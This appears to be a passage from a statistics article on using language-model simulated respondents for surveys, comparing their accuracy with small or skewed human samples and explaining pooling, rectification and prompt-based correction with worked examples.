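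A researcher who uses a model has to assume that the new question resembles the old ones. Tan and Zrnic (2026) formalize this assumption as exchangeability in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*. Questions are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as if someone had drawn them all from one pool and shuffled them. The model's error on the new question is then equally likely to have any rank among all its errors. With 19 past questions and one new one, there is a 5% chance that the new error is the largest of the 20, so the researcher can use the largest past error as a 95% bound.

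If the largest of 19 past errors was 16 points and the model now estimates 50%, the interval runs from 34% to 66%, plus a margin for Monte Carlo error. Tan and Zrnic tested their method on simulated ratings of social and political groups, using 33 ratings from an earlier survey wave to set the width. The ordinary intervals were far too narrow and missed the true averages, while the widened ones contained them about 85% of the time, as intended.

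The assumption is reasonable when the old and new questions concern the same population and similar subjects, use the same kind of answer scale, and are equally unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. It fails if the researcher turns to the model because the new question is unusual. The simulated poll that Morris and colleagues ran was far more accurate on presidential approval than on awareness of events in Venezuela, so a researcher could not have foreseen the larger error from a record built on approval ratings. Tan and Zrnic also describe a version that gives more weight to the most relevant past questions, but its guarantee weakens as the new question becomes less like them.

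### Large misses on single questions

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% coverage is an average over the whole pool of questions. Bang and colleagues treated their best model's estimates as if they came from 23 randomly sampled people, and the resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the published shares. A researcher with one question about last week's news cannot rely on that average, because they already know their question is not typical.

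The model's accuracy on individual questions was about as uneven as a small random sample's. For each question, Bang and colleagues calculated how large a random sample would have an expected squared error equal to the model's actual squared error. The median was 59 people, and the middle half of the questions ranged from 22 to 179. If 23 random people answered a series of yes/no questions, the same calculation would give a median of about 51 and a middle half of roughly 17 to 227. Unlike the model, a random sample has a margin of error that is valid for each question, whatever its topic, because the respondents are drawn at random.

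A convenience sample lacks that guarantee too. Some of the German vaccination surveys described earlier gave estimates that were far too low and others far too high, so nobody could have used their typical error to tell which way a particular survey was wrong. Professional polls can also be far off. PBS's *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this year* describes a Democratic Senate primary in Michigan in which Abdul El-Sayed had double-digit leads in the polls and won by one point. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Francesca Hong led in the polls and lost. Not all of this error came from recruitment bias, since voters may have changed their minds and pollsters had to guess who would turn out.

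The warning against relying on a model for one important question therefore also applies to an unchecked convenience sample. A convenience sample has an advantage over a model only if the researcher collects information that can reveal its skew, such as past vote, education or region, and can find reliable population figures for comparison.

### Tests against election results

Surveys share some of their biases with the samples that researchers compare to them, so benchmarks that don't come from surveys, such as election results, are especially useful. In Verasight's test on 14 Senate races in 2026, simulated voters missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages missed it by 6.4. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a population table they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the probability that each persona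 would vote for each candidate.

Most of the difference in error between the simulation and the polls came from a Republican lean that affected every race. The simulated margins were too Republican by 5.7 points on average, and the polls' margins by 3.8. With this average lean removed, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The simulation also understated the differences between demographic groups, and it was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

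Verasight has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells surveys of real people. More importantly, the test compared the simulation with polling averages, not small samples. The simulation's 8.3-point error in the margin equals a 4.15-point error in a candidate's share. Near an even split, a random sample of about 145 voters per state would be equally accurate, and the polling averages were as accurate as a random sample of about 244. A random sample of 50 voters per state would have missed the margin by about 14 points, which suggests that the simulated voters would have beaten a survey of that size, even though they did worse than professional polling.

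That result may be weak evidence of GPT-6 Sol's knowledge of public opinion, because a table of voters that matches the 2024 result already contains most of the information needed to predict the next election in the same state. Few survey questions have comparable data to start from.

Jonaitis and colleagues, in their forecast for *PS: Political Science & Politics*, gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, current news. The estimates favoured the Democrats more than those from personas with only demographic details. The resulting Democratic lead in the House elections was ten points larger than in the polling average. The researchers describe leftward bias as a persistent challenge and say their comparisons do not conclusively establish predictive accuracy.

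Verasight's simulation leaned more Republican than the polls, while Jonaitis and colleagues' leaned more Democratic. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two simulations used different methods and covered different races. But correcting every silicon sample for a supposed left-wing bias would have made Verasight's forecasts worse.

### Ranking products with simulated consumers

Some of the best evidence for simulated respondents comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, a consumer goods company, and PyMC Labs, a data science consultancy.

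When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, GPT-4o usually answered 3, whereas most people answered 4 or 5. The spread of answers became much more realistic when each simulated consumer replied in a sentence or two and a separate program converted the reply into a rating. The program represented the reply's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how close it was to five reference statements, one for each rating. A reply close to the statement for 4 and fairly close to the one for 5 counted as a mixture of those ratings.

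Maier and colleagues' main result is that the method "achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability". This figure is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of answers that were right. They repeatedly split each survey's participants into random halves and calculated how strongly the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated ratings and one human half, and divided it by the correlation between the two human halves. The correlation between the simulated and human averages was about 0.72.

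A model could score above 100%, because each human half contains sampling error and a model that predicted every product's true average would not. If the two halves correlate at 0.75, such a model would correlate at √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with either half and score about 115%. The published figures imply that the correlation between the halves was between about 0.75 and 0.80.

The result can also be expressed as a number of respondents. This rough calculation is not from the paper. If m random people rate each product, their averages have a correlation with the true averages of

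√(m / (m + k))

where k is the variance between people divided by the variance between products. An average half-survey had about 80 people, so the halves' correlation implies a k of 20 to 27. GPT-4o's score then corresponds to a correlation with the true averages of about 0.8, which a panel of about 40 people per product would match. Someone who wants to rank 57 ideas would have to interview more than 2,000 people to do as well.

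The simulated panels were much less accurate about the level of demand than about how products ranked. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.8, compared with 4.0 for people, and it rated unpopular products too low. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, its estimate of a single product's average was about as accurate as one from ten people. Improving one kind of accuracy can also reduce the other. Removing all demographic details from the prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash brought the spread of ratings closer to the human one, but the ranking score fell from about 92% to 50%.

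The study's main weakness is that the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these same 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on new ones. In a partial check, they wrote new statements for a different question, about the product's relevance, and Gemini scored 82%. They also caution that the models had probably learned from abundant online discussion of such products, and that the method would not work where little discussion exists. Both models are now old, though, and newer ones may rank products better.

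A biased human panel could also rank products well. If people who join online panels rate every product half a point too high, the error doesn't change the ranking, and 50 of them rank products as well as 50 random people. Companies choosing between a small panel and a model should therefore ask whether the bias differs from product to product.

### Choosing between the two

Before judging a published figure, a reader needs to know whether people answered the questions. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes an Axios report that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The figure came from the company Aaru, and Axios did not mention that the respondents were language models.

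A researcher choosing a source for a new study can then proceed as follows.

1. Define the estimand. A share, a ranking and a gap between groups need separate evidence, as the product study shows. For questions about recent events, or about how opinions go together, even a skewed sample of people is usually the safer choice.

2. Estimate the recruitment bias. Include a few questions with known answers that are related to the subject, weight the sample to match them, and allow for some remaining difference between people who took part and similar people who did not. Convert the result into a worth with the formula above, using a range of biases rather than a single guess.

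3. Measure the model's past errors. Collect at least 19 similar questions about the same population, with results published after the model's training, and fix the prompt before looking at them. Calculate the model's worth and note its largest errors. If no similar questions exist, its average worth on other subjects is only a loose guide.

4. Compare the two worths. An estimate of a model's worth from other surveys can be far off, so a small difference should not decide the matter.

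5. Consider the cost of a large miss. Work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision, and whether each source could plausibly be that wrong.

Suppose a researcher interviews 50 acquaintances about lowering the voting age and expects the estimate to be off by six to ten points from bias that remains after weighting. If true support is 40%, the estimate is as accurate as one from 16 to 29 random respondents. On 25 recent policy questions, a model was as accurate as 40 random respondents, and its largest error was 17 points. The model is the better choice for deciding whether the subject deserves a proper survey, since a mistake in that decision would do little harm.

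Neither source is good enough for a campaign that will spend its whole budget only if support is above 35%, when the true figure may be only five points from that threshold. The model could plausibly be wrong by 17 points, and the sample of acquaintances could be wrong by about 24 if a ten-point bias and the usual 14-point margin for chance fell in the same direction. Even 100 people drawn at random would leave a margin of almost ten points, so the campaign needs about 400 random interviews to bring the margin down to five.

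## Combining a few real answers with a model

A researcher with 50 interviews and a language model can combine them by pooling, which averages the two estimates, or by rectification, which uses the interviews to measure the model's error and subtract it. The researcher can also put real survey results in the model's prompt before asking about something the survey didn't cover. All of these methods work best with a random sample, so someone who has interviewed only friends or students needs to know how much of the sample's skew remains in the combined estimate.

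### Pooling

Pooling counts the model's estimate as a number of extra respondents. If n people give a sample share of x, the model estimates a share of c, and the researcher counts the model as w respondents, then

pooled estimate = (n × x + w × c) / (n + w)

Bang and colleagues show that the best w is r, the model's worth in respondents. As before, the sample's expected squared error is V/n and the model's is V/r, where V is the variance of one person's answer. A random sample's chance error is unrelated to the model's error, so the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is

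(n² × V/n + w² × V/r) / (n + w)²

When w equals r, the error simplifies to V/(n + r), the error of a random sample of n + r people. Fifty random interviews pooled with a model with r = 23 are therefore as accurate, on average, as 73 random interviews.

A rough value of r is good enough. Any w up to 2r gives a lower expected error than the interviews alone, and a w of 3r raises the squared error by at most 12.5%. Bang and colleagues used rough estimates of the models' worth from other surveys, and pooling still beat the interviews alone for all sixteen models on all eight sets of questions, with 5, 20 or 100 people per question. Pooling the interviews with a combination of the models made estimates from 5 people as accurate as interviews with 29, those from 20 as accurate as interviews with 43, and those from 100 as accurate as interviews with 123.

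The weight given to the simulated estimate has to reflect the model's bias as well as the variation in its simulated answers. Hou and Wang give the example of a random sample with a standard error of 5 points and a simulated estimate with a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. The best weight for the simulated estimate is 20%, but a researcher who considered only the standard errors would give it 96%.

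Pooling improves accuracy on average but not on every question. Suppose true support on one question is 40%, and a model that is worth 23 random interviews on average is off by 20 points. Pooling it with 100 random interviews raises the typical error from 4.9 points to 5.5. A 95% interval calculated as if there were 123 respondents would contain the truth about 89% of the time. With only 20 interviews, the model has more than half the weight, and an interval calculated the same way would contain the truth about 78% of the time.

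If the sample is skewed, its weight should be the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate, not the number of people in it. In the previous section, 50 people with a six-point recruitment bias were worth 29 random people on a 60–40 question. If a model is worth 23 random people and its errors are unrelated to the sample's, weights of 29 and 23 give a combined estimate worth 52. Mistakenly giving the sample a weight of 50 would lower this only to 48.

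However, the two sources' errors may well be related. If true support for a lower voting age is 40%, but the estimate from recruits is 50% and the estimate from a model is 55%, every weighted average of the two is 10 to 15 points too high. A campus sample and a model that both lean left would often err in the same direction, and pooling them would help much less than the formula suggests.

### Rectification

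Rectification takes the model's estimate for the whole population and adds the average difference between real and predicted answers among the people interviewed. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, point out that for averages it follows the logic of the difference estimator, a much older survey method.

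The researcher needs a large file of people who represent the population, such as census records. The model predicts an answer for each person in the file and for each person interviewed, using the same characteristics for both. Let F be the average prediction for the file, f the average prediction for the people interviewed, and y their average real answer. Then

corrected estimate = F + (y − f)

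Suppose the model predicts 55% support in the population and 57% in a random sample, but actual support in the sample is 42%. The corrected estimate is 55 + (42 − 57) = 40%. This removes the model's overestimate and adjusts for the sample having, by chance, slightly too many people of the kinds the model predicts will say yes.

If the predictions are poor, using them in full can add more error than it removes. A tuning weight, λ, controls how much they count:

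corrected estimate = y + λ(F − f)

With λ at 0, this is the ordinary sample average, and with λ at 1 it is the full correction. Let σ_Y² be the variance of people's answers, σ_f² the variance of the predictions, σ_Yf the covariance between them, n the number of people interviewed and M the number in the file. For a random sample, Hou and Wang give the variance as

(σ_Y² − 2λσ_Yf + λ²σ_f²)/n + λ²σ_f²/M

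and the weight that minimises it as

λ = σ_Yf / (σ_f² × (1 + n/M))

In their example, n is 100, M is 900, σ_Y² is 0.25, and σ_f² and σ_Yf are both 0.09. The best weight is 0.90. It lowers the variance from 0.0025 to 0.00169, so the 100 interviews combined with the model's answers are as precise as about 148 interviews alone. Generating more answers for the same 900 people would not increase M.

With the best weight and a very large file, the 100 interviews are as precise as

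n / (1 − ρ²)

interviews, where ρ is the correlation between real and predicted answers. The gain therefore depends on how well the model distinguishes people who say yes from people who say no. A model that predicts the same figure for everyone leaves the sample average unchanged, however accurate that figure is, because F and f are equal. Pooling can use such a figure, so a direct estimate of the population share is useful for pooling but not for rectification.

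The table compares the two methods for a random sample. Each entry is the number of random interviews that would be equally accurate.

| People interviewed | Pooling with a model worth 23 | Rectification, correlation 0.2 | Rectification, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 21 | 24 |
| 50 | 73 | 52 | 60 |
| 100 | 123 | 104 | 119 |
| 500 | 523 | 521 | 595 |
| 2,000 | 2,023 | 2,083 | 2,381 |

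Pooling in effect adds a fixed number of respondents, whereas rectification adds a percentage, so pooling is better for small samples and rectification for large ones. The rectification figures for small samples are slightly too high because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few people. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.2, estimating λ adds about as much error as rectification removes.

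Rectification uses the interviews to measure the model's error on the question at hand, so it doesn't rely on the model's record on other questions. With a reasonably large random sample, the usual 95% interval is therefore valid even if the model is badly biased.

### Rectification with a skewed sample

The error that remains after a full correction is

(model's average error in the population) − (model's average error among the people interviewed)

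The correction therefore removes all the bias if and only if the model's average error, however large, is the same among the recruits as in the population.

In the voting-age example, true support is 40%, but support among the recruits is 50%, and the model estimates 55% for the population. The table shows two possible reasons for the recruits' higher support. In one case, the sample contains too many young adults. In the other, it has the right mix of ages, but its members are unusually interested in politics, and the model has no information about their political interest.

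| | Too many young adults | Unusual interest in politics |
|---|---|---|
| Real support in the population | 40% | 40% |
| Real support among the recruits | 50% | 50% |
| Model's estimate for the population | 55% | 55% |
| Model's prediction for the recruits | 64% | 55% |
| Corrected estimate | 41% | 50% |

When age explains the skew, the model predicts higher support among the recruits too. It overestimates support by 15 points in the population and 14 among the recruits, so the correction leaves one point of error. When interest in politics explains the skew, the model makes the same prediction for the recruits as for everyone else. Its error is 15 points in the population but 5 among the recruits, so the corrected estimate equals the recruits' own average and keeps the whole ten-point selection bias.

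*Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post on these methods, notes that the corrected estimate is centred on the same quantity as the human estimate. Wei and Zhu similarly warn that the method doesn't by itself correct for people who refuse to take part or whom the survey can't reach. Telling the model how interested each recruit is in politics would help only if the population file also recorded political interest.

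Tuning can make the problem worse, because the formula for λ minimises variance and ignores selection bias. In the case where age explains the skew, a weight of 0.3 gives 50 + 0.3 × (55 − 64) = 47.3%, so most of the bias remains. A full weight isn't always safe either. In the earlier weighting example, young adults were 60% of the recruits but 20% of the population, and their support was 25 points higher than older adults'. If a model exaggerated this gap to 50 points, it would predict support 20 points higher among the recruits than in the population, and the full correction would lower the estimate from 50% to 30%.

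Weighting by age alone gave the right answer there. A model is more useful when the recruits differ from the population in many ways and are too few to weight by every characteristic. The researcher can also combine the two methods by weighting the gaps between real and predicted answers. Statisticians call this doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right. By Hou and Wang's formula, the bias in each group is the product of the two errors. If the assumed chance of taking part is 10% too high in a group where the model is ten points off, the bias for that group is about one point.

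Like ordinary weighting, this approach assumes that recruits hold the same views, on average, as other people with the same recorded characteristics. Hou and Wang suggest setting a limit on how far that assumption could be wrong. If the gap between real and predicted answers could be up to five points larger or smaller for recruits than for similar people who didn't take part, the corrected estimate could be off by up to five points, in addition to any error from chance. To limit the error in a difference between two groups, the researcher adds their limits together. These limits, like the earlier one on response rates, have to come from outside the sample.

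### Measured gains

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on three averages. One was Americans' daily energy intake, from a government diet survey. The other two were average answers to questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, about how people's standard of living compares with their parents' and whether Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major cases. Four models, including GPT-4o mini, generated answers using demographic details, personas based on people's earlier answers, or extra training on survey data. The researchers then corrected the estimates with answers from 100 real people.

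The paper's summary reports a bias, as a percentage of the true average, of 24% to 86% for synthesis alone and below 5% after rectification. The 24% comes from a baseline without a language model, which reused people's previous-day diets or chose survey answers at random. The language model methods had average errors of 35% to 86%, and the 86% is mostly due to one method's 181% error on energy intake. After tuned rectification, the four methods' average errors were between 2.8% and 5.4%, so one was slightly above the 5% given in the summary.

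Most of this improvement came from the 100 people. The average tuning weight was about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With a weight of 0.05, the corrected estimate is the human average plus one-twentieth of the difference between two averages of the model's predictions. A random sample of 100 people has no selection bias, so the model's contribution is better judged by the gain in effective sample size. This is the number of interviews that would give the same precision without a model. The largest gain was 14%, for diet with detailed personas. Averaged over the three questions, the gain ranged from 1% to 7%, depending on the method.

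Without tuning, rectification reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, so 100 interviews became as precise as 57 to 68. This is because the variance is lowest at the best weight and rises equally on both sides of it. A weight of 1 therefore gives a lower variance than a weight of 0 only if the best weight is above 0.5, and all three average weights were well below that.

Hou and Wang point out that the targets were the averages of the survey datasets themselves. For the two opinion questions, these datasets contained 691 and 643 people with complete answers, and the 100 people were drawn at random from them. The experiment therefore had no selection bias, and neither did Ivetta and colleagues' test of small samples. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed simple random sampling. Hou and Wang add that a fair comparison should count every human answer a method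 uses, including those used to train the model and tune the correction.

Krsteski and colleagues studied how to divide real answers between training a model and correcting it. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on its own training data are unusually small. With 1,000 answers on diet, the error was lowest when they used 20% for training and 80% for correction.

Correcting the overall average can also make a group's estimate worse. When the researchers applied the same overall correction to all the simulated diets, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A researcher who wants group estimates should measure the model's error in each group, which takes more interviews.

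Large studies have found similarly modest gains. In their mixed subjects design, Broska and colleagues (2025) apply rectification to experiments and calculate the cheapest mix of real and simulated participants for a required precision. They combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, which Broska co-wrote, the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. If the formula for averages applied to these effects, the correlation between real and predicted decisions would be about 0.35. Van Loon and Kanopka also study predictions as a supplement to human data in experiments, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

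Wei and Zhu tested whether language models are the best source of predictions by comparing them with conventional statistical models. They used 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey, with the conventional models trained on people's answers to the same surveys. Their population file contained more than three million records from the American Community Survey.

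| Source of predictions | Gain for health averages | Gain for opinion averages |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

With the statistical models, gains reached about 35% for self-rated health and physical limitations, but just over 20% for marijuana legalisation and home ownership. Gains were usually smaller for estimates of differences between groups that adjusted for other characteristics. On the opinion questions, the model trained on earlier years improved those estimates by only 1% to 3%.

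The language models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a statistical model trained on nearly 47,000 earlier answers gained only 7.5% on opinions, which suggests that the characteristics in census files explain little of what people think. Park and colleagues' simulations based only on demographic details suggest the same.

Language models have an advantage on new questions, which have no training data. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health correlated at 0.44 with real answers, while a statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after 1,000. A researcher with 50 interviews on an unfamiliar subject has too few answers to train a good statistical model, so a language model may be the better choice despite its smaller average gain.

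Whether a small gain is worth the work depends on the size of the survey. If the predictions explain 5% of the variance in answers, 10,000 interviews become as precise as about 10,530. At roughly $4.50 an interview, the price Morris and colleagues' figures imply, that saves about $2,400. With 50 interviews, the same model saves about $12. *This human study did not involve human subjects* raises the related doubt that a researcher with enough interviews to measure a model's error reliably may already have enough to answer the original question.

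### Real answers in the prompt

Bang and colleagues also gave models real results from one part of a survey and asked them to estimate the rest. They used 246 questions from five weekly polls that YouGov ran for *The Economist* in October and November 2026. The prompt named the population and the month, then listed other questions from the same poll with their published percentages.

| Information given to Claude Fable 5.2 | Worth in respondents |
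|---|---|
| No real results | 31 |
| No real results, but averaged with twelve other models | 33 |
| Results of three other questions | 39 |
| Results of ten other questions | 45 |
| Results of half the survey (29 questions on average) | 51 |

Before rounding, three real results added 7 respondents and half the survey's results added 19, while twelve more models added 1.5. With half the survey's results, all thirteen models improved by factors of 1.2 to 2.0. In a later test on two new polls, eleven models improved by factors of 1.5 to 2.5.

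Real results help because a model tends to make similar errors on related questions. Suppose a model estimates that 55% of all adults and 72% of young adults support a lower voting age, when the true figures are 40% and 60%. A researcher who knows the overall result can keep the model's 17-point gap and add it to the real figure:

group estimate = real overall result + (model's group estimate − model's overall estimate)

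This gives 40 + (72 − 55) = 57%, which reduces the error from 12 points to 3. If the model's two errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, the subtraction multiplies its worth by

1 / (2(1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.8, the subtraction multiplies the worth by 2.5, whereas averaging two models with equally correlated errors adds only 11%. The subtraction helps only if the correlation is above 0.5, as with corrections between related questions.

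Bang and colleagues found correlations of 0.68 to 0.89 between models' errors for a group and their errors for the whole population. On average, Claude Fable 5.2's estimate for a group was as accurate as a survey of 27 people from that group. Subtracting the model's error for the whole population raised this number to 116, and putting the overall survey result in the prompt raised it to 163. With the overall result in the prompt, the model's estimates were as accurate as surveys of 103 Black and 118 Hispanic people, fewer than the roughly 170 and 200 interviewed in the weekly polls.

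The model should estimate the group and the population in the same request. In a separate test on Democrats, Republicans and independents, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates after the subtraction were worth 99 people when it estimated both together and 65 when it estimated them separately.

These overall results came from polls of about 1,400 to 3,200 registered voters, so they contained little chance error. A researcher with 50 interviews has a much less precise overall result, and its error affects the estimate for every group. If the two sources of error simply add up, the worth for a group would be about

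1 / (1/163 + 1/50) = 38

which is above 27 but far below 163. Results from other questions are less sensitive to sample size, probably because chance errors on many questions partly cancel. When Bang and colleagues replaced the published results with simulated samples of 100 people, six models kept at least 79% of their improvement.

Asking a question directly works better than having a model estimate the result from real answers to other questions. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and pooling the results with Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions and letting the model estimate the rest was worth 72. If a questionnaire must be shortened, it helps to keep at least one question from each set of similar ones. When the prompt included a result from the same set, such as another politician's favourability rating,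 the strongest models' estimates were worth more than five times as many respondents.

A recent survey result for the same question is better still. For 44 questions that YouGov repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as accurate an estimate as a sample of 286 respondents. Giving Claude Fable 5.2 the earlier result and asking it to estimate the new one raised that to 390.

### Skew in the prompt

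Selection bias in a survey can carry over into estimates that combine the survey with a model. Suppose a researcher asks campus recruits whether 16-year-olds should vote in local elections, and wants to estimate support for letting 16-year-olds vote in national ones. True support is 45% for local elections and 40% for national ones, and the model overestimates both by 15 points, at 60% and 55%. Adding the model's difference between the two questions to the true local result gives 45 + (55 − 60) = 40%, which is correct. But if 55% of the recruits support the local proposal, the same calculation gives 50%. The model's error still cancels out, but the estimate is ten points too high because of the recruits' selection bias.

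Bang and colleagues' results may partly reflect this effect. On 206 of the weekly questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents with no real results in the prompt, 31 with 29 results from other pollsters' surveys in the same week, 33 with results from the previous week's YouGov poll, and 54 with results from the same poll as the questions being estimated. Similar questions within a poll explain part of this difference. But the results in the prompt also came from the same respondents as the answers the model had to estimate, so adapting to that poll's lean would have improved the model's score even if it moved the estimates further from public opinion. The researchers acknowledge this overlap. Comparing the estimates with an independent survey would show how much of the improvement holds for the population.

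On the 107 questions that shared no answer options with the results in the prompt, results from the same poll had a smaller advantage. The model was worth 29 respondents without real results, 34 with other pollsters' results and 40 with results from the same poll. Other pollsters' results can't show how one particular sample leans, so the improvement from 29 to 34 is more likely to reflect real knowledge of public opinion.

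All of these tests used professional polls, so they don't show how a model would treat results from 50 students, or whether it would adjust for the sample if the prompt described the students. If it didn't adjust, a ten-point bias in the overall result would carry over to the estimate for every group. On a question that splits 60–40, that bias alone would make the estimates no more accurate than a random sample of 24 people per group. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 27 without any real results. A researcher should weight a skewed sample before putting its results in a prompt, or use a good published survey instead if one covers the same subject.
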